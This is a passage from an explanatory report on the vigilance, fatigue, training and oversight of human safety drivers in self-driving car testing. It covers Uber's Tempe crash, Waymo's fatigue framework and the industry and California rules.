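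Vasquez had placed the phone within view before the drive began. This was deliberate distraction, unlike the vigilance decrement in Greenlee's experiments, whose participants were at least trying to watch. Neither a shorter stint nor practice in recognising hazards would have prevented it. Suitable countermeasures for deliberate distraction are enforced rules, a second person, and cameras checked by a person or an automated system.

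Experience may still have made the phone more tempting. By March, Vasquez had spent many evenings in a car that mostly drove itself without trouble, and each uneventful glance down would have made the next one seem safer. Training with staged failures might have weakened that confidence, as it did among the Berlin students. Uber's dummies were probably a poor substitute, since a trainee on a closed course expects obstacles.

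One crash cannot show that Uber's training was useless. The company's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and some attentive operators may have braked for pedestrians because of their training. But the case shows that a company knows little about the effects of its training if it seldom checks whether people follow it. Uber knew which courses Vasquez had passed and had a camera recording how she behaved alone in the car, but apparently nobody looked at the recordings until after the crash.

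### Complacency, oversight and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and having no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

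The investigators described long visual distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". They argued from decades of research, including Parasuraman and Manzey's review, that people become worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails. Uber should therefore have expected its operators to disengage and taken steps to prevent it. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He considered Uber itself complacent because it had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

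Marc Green, a specialist in human error, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. He agrees with the NTSB that dozens of routine laps inevitably eroded the driver's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also dislikes the term "automation complacency" because he thinks it places the fault inside the person's head. In an earlier part of his analysis, on the site Visual Expert, he criticises the Tempe police for ignoring the evidence that people supervising automated cars perform worse than ordinary drivers.

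Green has a point about the order of the causes. If any operator is likely to stop watching under these conditions, replacing the operator does not make the next drive much safer. But he overstates how inevitable the outcome was. The experiments show that people who try to watch will miss more as time goes on, but not that they will start a television programme before setting off. The NTSB also uses the term complacency mainly to criticise Uber for failing to guard against it, and federal rules bar the agency from assigning blame or legal liability.

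The NTSB's explanation also has a gap. The agency inferred complacency from Vasquez's behaviour, her experience of the route and research on other people, but none of this establishes why she chose to stream a programme. She may have trusted the car too much, been bored, or thought that nobody would find out. Lessons about the car's limits address only the first of these possibilities, but regular checks of the recordings could have caught her whatever the reason.

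### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external review. The internal review recommended looking for better ways to keep operators vigilant, and the external one recommended unannounced checks on them. Uber also hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, to advise on its safety culture, and closed its Arizona operation in May 2018, cutting about 300 jobs, according to KQED. In December 2018, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh with operators it now called "mission specialists".

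| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed | A camera that triggers a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor |
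| Phone rule | Part of a policy booklet | A separate document that each operator signs |
| Training | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with annual recertification |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while the ADS drove | Always on |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop |

Uber hardly changed the length of the initial training. It added material on distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two operators, but made larger changes to supervision and to the car. The new camera would very probably have sounded a chime during Vasquez's 26.5-second look at the console, 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor might not have seen the report in time to stop that drive, but would have known about her habit after her first shift with the phone.

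Uber also removed the one-second pause in braking and let the software brake hard even when it could only soften an impact. The software kept track of an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and accounted for the possibility of jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation was a modest test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

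The NTSB judged that the second operator and the new camera only began to make up for the earlier lack of oversight. Its report gives no figures on how attentively the mission specialists watched. Uber made all the changes together while moving to a short, slow route, so a good safety record afterwards could not have shown which changes worked.

### The recommendations and the criminal case

The NTSB made six recommendations, none for a particular kind of driver training. It asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to judge whether the assessments included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require an application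 with a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

Companies could already submit assessments to NHTSA voluntarily, and 16 had done so. At the NTSB's meeting on the crash, NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said that some of these assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Board member Jennifer Homendy accused NHTSA of putting technology ahead of saving lives.

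NHTSA (2020) formally responded to the NTSB in March 2020. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB was still asking for a requirement that companies provide safety information about systems under development and that this information be evaluated. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the state administrators as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought the Uber division. The NTSB can close a recommendation for several reasons, so these dates do not prove that anyone carried out either one. The page gives no closing date for the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona, and describes the assessments as still voluntary and unevaluated.

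Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

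## Waymo's programme, from the 2012–2013 employee trial to fatigue management

Uber's supervisors rarely looked at recordings of their safety drivers before the Tempe crash. Google had studied similar recordings of its employees about five years before the crash. Partly because of those recordings, its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, decided to build cars that would not need a human to take over. Waymo still needs safety drivers while it tests those cars, and it has published an unusually detailed plan for keeping them alert.

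### Google's employees on the freeway

By the autumn of 2012, Google had software that could steer a car within its lane and control its speed on freeways, and it wanted to know what people outside the project thought of the software. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how employees volunteered to use Lexus test cars for their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged manually, then settled into a single lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera would film them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do.

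The volunteers all said the system made commuting less stressful and tiring, and one found she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But the recordings showed one person turning round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Some used their phones and other devices extensively, or took their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, brief involuntary lapses into sleep, and a few slept for longer. By the end of the trial, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point.

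Favaro and colleagues report "incautious behavior" in 66 per cent of the sessions that lasted more than 30 minutes and 11 per cent of those under 15 minutes. Longer sessions leave more time for a lapse, but that probably explains only part of the difference. If lapses came at a constant rate, the long sessions would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce this difference. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes, the long ones would have had to average an hour and a half, which is long for a commute. So people probably became more careless the longer they drove, unless those with long commutes were more careless to begin with. The pattern appeared within two weeks of regular use.

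Favaro and colleagues do not define incautious behaviour or give the number of participants. Fortune (2016) reported that Chris Urmson, who directed the project, said 140 employees had tested its cars. This was probably the same trial, because his account and Waymo's both include a sports-car owner who scoffed at the idea and then changed his mind.

The MIT study of Tesla drivers found no missed hazards, but it covered only disengagements. Google's recordings also captured lapses during which nothing went wrong. Google's figures show that people often stopped watching, but not how many hazards they would have missed.

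### Why Google gave up on human fallback

Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged enough to take over, but the research it looked at was discouraging. In a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In an NHTSA study, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 500 metres. Google also doubted that drivers would understand the traffic around them when they took over.

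John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later called the footage "pretty scary" and said that people struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness", as Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports. The company concluded that it was unsafe to rely on drivers to take over when an alert sounded. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, the trial lasted only a few weeks, and Krafcik said that the company changed course in 2013. It decided to develop a Level 4 system, which has to handle its own failures.

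The trial was one reason for the change, and another was that Google wanted to help people who cannot drive. Favaro and colleagues also describe inattention as just one of the reasons. Jalopnik calls the trial's role as a turning point part of "Waymo's corporate narrative". The story suits Waymo commercially because it makes the driver assistance that its rivals sell look dangerous.

The published accounts mention no reminders for inattentive volunteers to watch the road. The trial is therefore good evidence that two hours of training, a signed promise and a camera that only records will not keep ordinary commuters attentive. It does not show how they would have behaved with attention reminders like those in the Volvo experiments, or with a supervisor who could intervene.

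Aiming for Level 4 also left the vigilance problem unsolved during testing, because Waymo's safety drivers, whom it calls autonomous specialists, have to watch a car that is meant to drive without them.

### A sleeping driver in 2018

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo minivan crashed on a freeway in Mountain View, California, while its lone safety driver was asleep. According to Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which draws on a report by the technology site The Information, the driver seems to have dozed off after about an hour on the road and touched the accelerator, which switched the automation off. He did not respond to the bell signalling manual mode or to a second sound that followed. The car hit the median, which woke him. Nobody was hurt, and he drove back to the office. He later left the company.

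Waymo responded by putting two people in each car on night shifts. Someone at a company meeting asked whether drivers were on the road too long and was told that drivers could take a break whenever they needed one. That policy works only if drivers notice how tired they are, and Favaro and colleagues warn that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy.

In Transport Topics' *Waymo Sees Human Drivers in Autonomous Cars for Foreseeable Future*, former Waymo test drivers said the hardest part of the job was staying alert through hours of dull, repetitive cruising. To avoid drowsiness, one would stop to do jumping jacks, open the windows and turn up the radio.

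Waymo (2020) listed a fatigue management programme for its vehicle operators among its safety practices but gave few details. It published the full framework, *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, in August 2022, with twenty measures to prevent, detect and respond to fatigue before, during and after a drive. Favaro told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022) that cameras can help but drivers also need better training, regular self-assessments and frequent breaks.

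The framework covers fatigue from poor sleep and monotonous work, but mostly leaves aside deliberate distraction, such as the phone use in Google's trial. It consists largely of recommendations to the other companies that employ the specialists and decide on their shifts, retraining and suspension. Favaro and colleagues do not report how consistently those companies follow the recommendations.

### Training and shifts

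New specialists take classroom lessons, practise on closed courses and learn defensive driving. They also learn what causes fatigue, how to recognise it in themselves and what to do about it. Favaro and colleagues want trainers, support staff and test engineers to take fatigue training as well, so that the people who plan or oversee a drive understand the risks of fatigue.

After initial training, a new specialist works alongside a second specialist. An assessment and a series of trial assignments then determine whether the new specialist may work alone, and only with certain versions of the software. A specialist with frequent or severe fatigue gets another assessment and more support before moving to solo work. Retraining and recertification are available later.

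This staged promotion gives Waymo time to see how a person copes with monotony, which a written test cannot measure. But new specialists work alongside a colleague until they are promoted, and someone who stays alert in a shared car may not do so alone at night. Early solo shifts therefore need at least as much scrutiny as shared ones.

Favaro and colleagues also question the idea that drivers of nearly finished prototypes need less specialised training than those who test early versions. A more capable car needs fewer interventions, so its driver has less to do and may become more tired or complacent. Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation in general.

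Specialists should keep stable hours where possible. If their shifts have to change, start times should move later, for example by two hours a day, because moving them earlier tends to disturb sleep more. Specialists should have extended time off before they return to earlier starts. The framework sets no maximum time at the wheel, whereas Uber limited it to four hours a shift after the Tempe crash.

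### One drowsy driver's shift

Suppose a specialist has slept badly and is working alone on a quiet evening. Before setting off, she fills in an online survey based on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). She rates how she felt over the previous five minutes as 5. If she had chosen 6, "some signs of sleepiness", she and her supervisor would have been expected to consider an extra break, followed by another survey.

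Employers are not supposed to use the survey to judge performance, since that would encourage specialists to exaggerate their alertness. But supervisors see the answers, and an employer may eventually suspend the driving privileges of someone who is repeatedly fatigued. A tired driver may therefore still understate their fatigue to protect their job, choosing 5 instead of 6.

For the next 40 minutes, the car drives without trouble. The specialist could comment on its driving or label things she sees, but she has stopped doing either. The car's software tracks the time or distance since she last did something. *Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (CaveLie, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), a Waymo patent application, describes this method. After a long enough gap, a recorded voice asks her about the current driving conditions, and she must press a particular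 button on the steering wheel to answer. The gaps vary so that experienced specialists cannot predict when the next question will come.

If a specialist misses a question, a second one follows. If she misses that too, the car may sound an alert, or support staff may call her or start watching her on video. These in-car tasks both stimulate drivers and test whether they are alert, but the two purposes can conflict. Specialists may ignore any question when the road needs their attention, so a missed answer could mean that the driver was drowsy or that she was watching a cyclist. Asking only after a period of inactivity makes it less likely that she was busy with the road, though a driver can watch intently without touching anything.

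A camera tracks the safety driver's eyes and head. When the system detects signs of fatigue, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends live video to several remote raters, who independently judge the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale.

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Not drowsy | Normal, fast blinks and short glances at the surroundings |
| Slightly drowsy | Longer glances and slower blinks |
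| Moderately drowsy | Rubbing the face or eyes, restless movements, or staring at a fixed point |
| Very drowsy | Eyes closed for two seconds or longer, or rolling upwards or sideways |
| Extremely drowsy | Eyes closed for more than four seconds, with large movements on dozing off or waking |

The raters also routinely check all the specialists. They cannot tell which videos the camera system has flagged, so a flag should not influence their judgement. If a single rater sees severe fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor acts at once while other raters review the assessment. Provided that enough raters are available, the routine checks guard against the camera system missing signs of fatigue, and the review guards against one rater overreacting.

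If a specialist's foot slips onto the accelerator now, the automation will switch off, as it did in the 2018 crash. The car alerts her immediately, then again if she seems not to have noticed that the automation is off. The second alert also depends on the car's speed, how she took control, and what she did before and after, because another sound might distract her in an emergency takeover. If she doesn't respond, support staff may also receive an alert.

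The driver in 2018 slept through two sounds, so another might not have woken him. Support staff would be awake to receive an alert, but Waymo does not drive its cars by remote control, so they could do little more than try to wake him. Preventing the accidental takeover would be safer, but if the car waits to confirm that a driver meant to take control, it also delays a driver who has just seen a pedestrian.

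In this case the raters find the specialist very drowsy, and a supervisor tells her to take a break. She might exercise, sing or talk to someone during the break. Afterwards she reports level 7 on another survey. Someone collects her and the car, and her employer gives her work off the road. If this keeps happening, the employer may review her shifts and offer more training before considering suspension.

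Offering tired specialists non-driving work gives them a reason to report their fatigue, because they can stop driving without going home. This helps only if the employer has a replacement driver or can cancel the drive, and if specialists don't lose pay or chances of promotion for switching.

### Why a second specialist was not enough

At the time of the Tempe crash, most companies put two people in each test car, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard by switching to one. Waymo's framework allows either arrangement. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that a second specialist may help in some cases, but found several reasons not to rely on a second specialist to detect fatigue.

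The second specialist sits to one side, facing forward, with a poor view of the driver's face. Other duties may also distract them, so they can miss subtle signs or fail to notice that several small ones add up. If their only duty is to watch the driver, the work is monotonous and they may struggle to stay alert themselves.

Waymo also held listening sessions with its specialists and found that they were reluctant to admit tiredness in front of a colleague and took some pride in not showing it. They were reluctant to report people they felt close to. When they took extra breaks, they tended to time them to suit their partner rather than their own need for rest.

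Working in pairs also made specialists feel less responsible for monitoring their own fatigue. They tended to assume they were fine until their partner said otherwise. If the partner could not see the signs or did not want to mention them, neither person spoke up.

These observations are plausible, but Favaro and colleagues do not say how many specialists they consulted or compare fatigue in cars with one and two people. Waymo also saves on staff if it puts only one specialist in each car. It responded to the 2018 crash by adding a second person at night, presumably because it expected that person to keep at least some drivers from falling asleep.

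A second person can make drowsiness less likely by providing conversation, even if they are a poor judge of it. A safety driver at a company Quartz does not name described working shifts of 10 or 11 hours alone and finding it hard to stay focused without anyone to talk to. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* describes a simulator experiment by Bier and colleagues in which having a co-driver delayed fatigue, as did a quiz game about the drive. Waymo's objections are to using a second specialist to detect fatigue, so they do not contradict that finding.

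A partner can also notice a phone more easily than a sign of drowsiness such as a slow blink. Vasquez looked down so often that anyone sitting next to her would have had many chances to see what she was doing. A company therefore has more reason to pay for a second person if it worries mainly about deliberate distraction than if it worries mainly about sleepiness.

### What evidence supports the measures

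Waymo has published no outcome data on the measures in its framework. Favaro and colleagues write that more than ten years on the road have shown the framework to be useful, but they do not report how often specialists became drowsy before and after Waymo introduced a measure, how many questions they missed or how often the raters agreed. They acknowledge that many of the methods need more research, because most earlier studies examined tasks other than supervising advanced automation. They therefore use several overlapping measures, so that one may catch what another misses.

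This is a reasonable way to manage a serious risk but makes it harder to tell which measures work. The independent evidence is also uneven.

| Measure | Evidence from elsewhere | What it leaves open for safety drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness self-reports | Shuttle operators in Linköping rarely felt sleepy but often failed to look where they should | Whether low ratings mean that a driver will notice hazards |
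| Remote raters | Studies of real driving found problems with observers' ratings of sleepiness | Whether several raters with better video can overcome them |
| In-car tasks | Drivers feel more alert for a short time | Whether they notice failures sooner |
| Breaks | Rest could restore the performance of Mackworth's observers | How long the benefit lasts during a driving shift |
| Later shift starts | A study of electronics workers found that the direction of rotation affected sleep | Whether better sleep reduces missed hazards |

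The evidence favours scheduling breaks in advance. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which well-rested people in an automated car reached medium-to-high fatigue within 35 minutes, while manual drivers showed almost none in an hour. Among people short of sleep, half of those in the automated car were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes, while manual drivers took 45 to 50 minutes to reach the same level.

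Simulators are duller than real roads, but Google's employees also behaved worse in sessions longer than half an hour. A driver who waits to feel tired before asking for a break may therefore wait too long. Waymo's invited breaks partly address this, because a supervisor or an automated system can propose one. But unlike scheduled changes of driver, they still depend on someone or something detecting a problem first.

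### In-car tasks and conversation

In-car tasks have more directly relevant independent research behind them than Waymo's other measures. Favaro and colleagues justify them with the theory that people perform best with moderate stimulation. They cite a 2009 experiment in which an interactive task relieved signs of fatigue in drivers, but only briefly. Because the effect is brief, Waymo's software repeats the questions whenever the driver has been inactive for long enough.

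*Small Talk, Big Impact?* tested a more conversational version in a real automated car. Forty people rode in a Renault on a closed track in Australia, first with videos to watch and several requests to take over, then on seven identical laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with a voice assistant based on a large language model. It asked, for example, what they could see around the car and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 continued in silence.

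Everyone rated their sleepiness on the scale that Waymo uses, before the drive and at the start of the fifth and seventh laps. The groups did not differ significantly in the first two ratings. After the conversation, those who had talked rated themselves less sleepy than before, and significantly less sleepy than the silent group did. Videos also showed them looking around more and making fewer restless movements, although some carried on yawning and blinking slowly.

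The conversation clearly made people feel more alert, but the last rating came only about a minute after it ended. The researchers left open how long the effect lasts and did not report whether people who had talked were better at noticing hazards. The participants were not especially sleepy before the conversation. Their average rating was 4.3, well below the level at which Waymo suggests considering a break. They were also riding in a Level 3 car that would ask them to take over, so they didn't have to watch for failures as a safety driver does.

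Nearly everyone thought the assistant helped them stay awake, but some found it boring or annoying. Several people who already felt alert, including some who distrusted the car, found it distracting, which supports Waymo's decision to ask questions only after a period of inactivity. One participant suggested two or three minutes of conversation every 20 minutes, "nothing more". Novelty may have contributed to the effect, because each person had only one conversation during the drive, whereas a safety driver could answer similar questions for months.

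Simulator research suggests that conversation may improve people's performance as well as how they feel. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* describes an experiment by Mahajan and colleagues in which a voice assistant spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute automated drive, giving hazard alerts and mock reminders and making general conversation. Participants were less sleepy than those without the assistant and had no microsleeps. A follow-up found them 39 per cent more likely to complete a takeover successfully. Because the assistant also warned about hazards, conversation may not account for all of the improvement.

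Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues tested 39 people in a driving simulator in France for *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024). The car controlled its speed while participants steered. Electronic signs above the road showed messages, and participants had to take full control if a message indicated they would need to change lanes. They completed the route once with the signs alone and once with a voice that also read out each message.

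With the voice, drivers responded 158 metres before the sign on average, compared with 67 metres without it. They also distinguished better between messages that required action and those that did not. Part of this benefit was built into the design, because the voice started 250 metres before the sign, when drivers could not yet read the text. Still, the result shows that a spoken message can inform people before they can read the same information on a sign.

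The researchers also tested whether the voice made drivers more alert to other things. Participants had to brake when the car ahead slowed down, but not when its brake lights flashed briefly. They were no faster or more accurate in the drive with the voice than in the one without it.

Pi-Ruano and colleagues nevertheless see signs that the voice had a lasting effect. The group that had the voice on its first drive braked after 1.8 seconds on average across both drives, compared with 2.15 seconds for the group that had it on the second. The researchers suggest that hearing the voice early kept the first group alert throughout. Brain recordings fit this idea. Alpha activity, a possible sign of low alertness, was higher on the second drive than on the first only in the group that started without the voice.

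The order of the drives is weak evidence, however, because the two groups contained different people, who already differed in their tendency to let their minds wander. If the voice improved alertness directly, the group that began without it should have braked faster once it was on, but did not. The researchers suggest that growing tiredness cancelled out the benefit. This is possible, but a difference in reaction speed between the groups would produce the same pattern. Participants also reported about as many stray thoughts with the voice as without it.

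People in this experiment judged a message or a brake light about twice a minute and had to act on one about every two minutes, so they had much less idle time than a safety driver on a quiet road. An extra voice might help more when the driver has nothing else to do, but it could also do harm at the wrong moment. Casner and Schooler's pilots missed far more announcements when they had another duty.

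In-car tasks are therefore a reasonable way to interrupt drowsiness, but neither experiment shows that answering a question helps a driver notice an unrelated failure. Questions about the road seem more promising than arbitrary ones, since drivers have to look outside to answer them. Waymo could test this in its fleet by varying the type and frequency of questions and comparing how drivers respond in situations where engineers later judge that a takeover was necessary.

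### The programme since 2022

Favaro and colleagues say Waymo will keep changing the framework, but the company does not appear to have published a revised version. One sign of continued work is a patent application for the secondary alert. Waymo filed it in December 2024, and it was still under examination in April 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Secondary Disengage Alert for Autonomous Vehicles*. The application shows that Waymo thought the idea worth protecting, but not how its cars use the alert or how well it works.

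Waymo still needs safety drivers, even though its cars had driven 170 million fully autonomous miles in the United States by April 2026. That month, Waymo (2026) announced that it had begun automated driving in London with trained specialists behind the wheel. It had already tested the cars on closed courses, and local drivers had driven tens of thousands of miles manually on London's roads. Unfamiliar streets may keep the specialists busy at first. If the cars adapt well, the later months of testing will be quieter, which will increase the risk of fatigue.

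## Industry and government rules for training safety drivers

Waymo devised its fatigue framework for its own test programme. Industry bodies and governments also offer guidance to companies, but most of it is voluntary. The binding rules deal mainly with driving records and vehicle handling.

### Which rules are binding

The most detailed public guidance is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). The consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, wrote this voluntary guidance for companies testing Level 4 and 5 prototypes. SAE (2020) then added content from it to J3018, its own voluntary guidance for road tests at Levels 3 to 5, and reclassified J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice.

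BSI, Britain's national standards body, published *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884) for use with the government's code of practice on trials. The government updated the code on 24 June 2026, partly to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Most of the code consists of recommendations, but the text before this update, *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, described one legal requirement, which was that every trial have a safety driver or operator ready and able to override the vehicle, though not necessarily from inside it. This person was supposed to watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems so that they could take over even without a request from the vehicle.

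California's rules are legally binding. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the current version in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to have a permit to test on public roads and allows the DMV to suspend or revoke it.

| Document | Current version | Binding? |
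|---|---|---|
| Consortium's best practice | November 2019 | No |
| SAE J3018 | December 2020 | No |
| PAS 1884 | November 2021 | No |
| British code of practice | June 2026 | No, but the law requires someone able to override the vehicle |
| California's test-driver rules | April 2026 | Yes |

Voluntary guidance can still influence regulators. The consortium suggests that American states use its best practice to write questions for companies that want to test there. California drew on the consortium's work when it decided what safety information companies must give the state.

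### Selection, training and working conditions

The consortium covers far more of the job than California does.

| | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Three years' experience and no serious violations in the past three years | Licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
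| Other selection | Driving test, interviews, questionnaires, drug test and criminal record check | Drug and alcohol testing programme for drivers of heavy goods vehicles |
| Classroom | Traffic law, sensors, controls and the limits of the ADS | Instruction on the ADS, with no set format |
| Closed course | Vehicle handling, evasive manoeuvres and staged ADS failures | Practice in recovering from hazards, with no set location |
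| Supervised road driving | Gradual introduction under experienced staff | Instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver |
| Re-evaluation | Repeated knowledge and driving tests, plus refreshers | Continuing checks of eligibility, but no repeat test |
| Hours and breaks | Written limits, with a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline | Existing limits on working hours for heavy goods vehicles only |
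| Monitoring of the driver | Recording, with live alerts or periodic review | No camera or review of recordings required |

California's heavy-vehicle category starts at 10,001 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes, so a driver testing an ordinary robotaxi falls outside its limits on hours.

In J3018, SAE also advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers, who can show them how to react in different situations. Managers should explain any hardware or software update that affects how the vehicle drives. This would help with the Chinese safety driver's complaint that engineers gave only a rough idea of what a new version did. The December 2020 version of J3018 is still current, according to SAE International's listing.

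The UK government's 2019 code called for a "suitably licensed and trained" person to supervise the vehicle at all times and be ready to override it, according to AITPM's *No need for safety drivers in AVs, says UK government*. BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021) gives companies a standard way to select, train and monitor that person, for both prototype tests and passenger or freight trials. It applies to people inside the vehicle, or outside it if they keep it in sight. It also contains guidance on skills tests and refreshers, and makes the organisation running the trial responsible for keeping its operators' skills up to date.

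### Handling the vehicle and staying attentive

Most of the training in these documents prepares drivers to respond once they have noticed a problem. Under the consortium's best practice, recruits start in the classroom, then learn to brake, swerve and keep control while driving manually on a closed course. After a written exam and a driving test, they study the ADS and watch it respond to actors performing scripted movements. Trainers then stage failures that require the recruits to intervene. Recruits must pass another written test and closed-course assessment before supervising the vehicle on public roads.

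California's required training has a similar emphasis. Companies must teach their drivers the capabilities and limits of the ADS and have them practice recovering from hazardous situations. These skills could help a safety driver who has noticed that the vehicle is about to hit something, but they would have been of little use to Vasquez, who was looking at the console.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium does address attention directly. Recruits learn techniques for staying focused and noticing when their attention slips. On the closed course, trainers frequently test their responses at random moments to make them more aware of their own attention. This resembles Casner and Schooler's proposal to teach people about their own lapses, which had little experimental support. The staged failures have better support, since the Berlin students who had seen their automated aid miss faults were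 much less likely to overlook the next one. The consortium also includes staged failures in refresher training, which would help if their effect fades over time.

Recruiters are supposed to look for applicants who expect the ADS to fail and are interested in technology without being "naively confident" about it. This matters because drivers in the Volvo experiments who trusted the car were more likely to crash. But recruiters can only use an interview to assess what applicants expect before they start, and in the Volvo experiments half an hour of faultless driving was enough to make many drivers trust the car.

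The rules on breaks and hours are less demanding than they appear. A break every two hours can relieve fatigue, but in Greenlee's second experiment most of the decline in detection came within the first 20 minutes. The consortium admits that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It suggests that companies adapt the federal limits for other transport workers, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers. A company that chose the truckers' limit could keep a safety driver at work longer than Uber did before the Tempe crash. Drivers may take extra breaks when they need them, but they must first notice that their attention has slipped.

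The consortium bans phones and limits conversation in the vehicle to topics related to safe operation. These rules reduce distraction, but complete silence could worsen passive fatigue, since a co-driver delayed fatigue in simulator research. Companies could limit both distraction and fatigue by encouraging crews to talk about the road and what the vehicle is doing.

The consortium recommends recording every safety driver and, depending on the system under test, sounding a warning when the driver looks away or seems drowsy. If there are no live warnings, it recommends reviewing the recordings periodically. This addresses one of Uber's main failings, since Uber had recordings of its drivers but seldom reviewed them. However, the consortium does not say how often to review them, so a company that checked a few drives a year could claim to be following the recommendation.

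### What California leaves to the driver

California's new wording on test drivers' attention is oddly loose. The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* previously required a test driver to be either in physical control of the vehicle or "actively monitoring" it and able to take over at once. The new rule replaces physical control with "situational awareness", an understanding of what the vehicle and surrounding traffic are doing. Read alone, this could mean that a driver who understands the situation does not have to actively monitor it.

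The definition of a test driver in the same rules makes that reading hard to defend. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that test drivers must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's physical response, and how the ADS interprets and handles the situation, and must be able to take over immediately. This describes the task clearly, but companies do not have to show how they will keep a driver performing it for a whole shift.

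The department requires companies that use remote drivers to describe how they assess fatigue risks and how they will reduce them. These companies must also design assessments that show whether each remote driver is ready for the assigned tasks. The rules contain no matching requirement for people in the driver's seat, although they may spend many quiet hours watching a single vehicle. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. California's test-driver rules do not specifically require such a plan.

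The state could still ask about test drivers' attention when it reviews a company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that testing will not create unreasonable risk. Every application for a permit to test with a driver must describe the company's safety case. The required topics include safety management and operational safety, and the department may consult outside experts. However, the required topics do not explicitly include test drivers' attention, and companies must describe their evidence but need not submit all of it.

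California has also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement, or switch from automated to manual control. They must instead report malfunctions that kept the ADS from driving reliably and led a test driver to take over. The department dropped the older reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and were little help in judging safety. The change may make companies more willing to let drivers intervene early, since cautious takeovers no longer add to a published total. But the state will also receive less information about unnecessary takeovers. Companies need to count these to tell whether a driver has become less perceptive or just more reluctant to act.

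### Evidence that the training works

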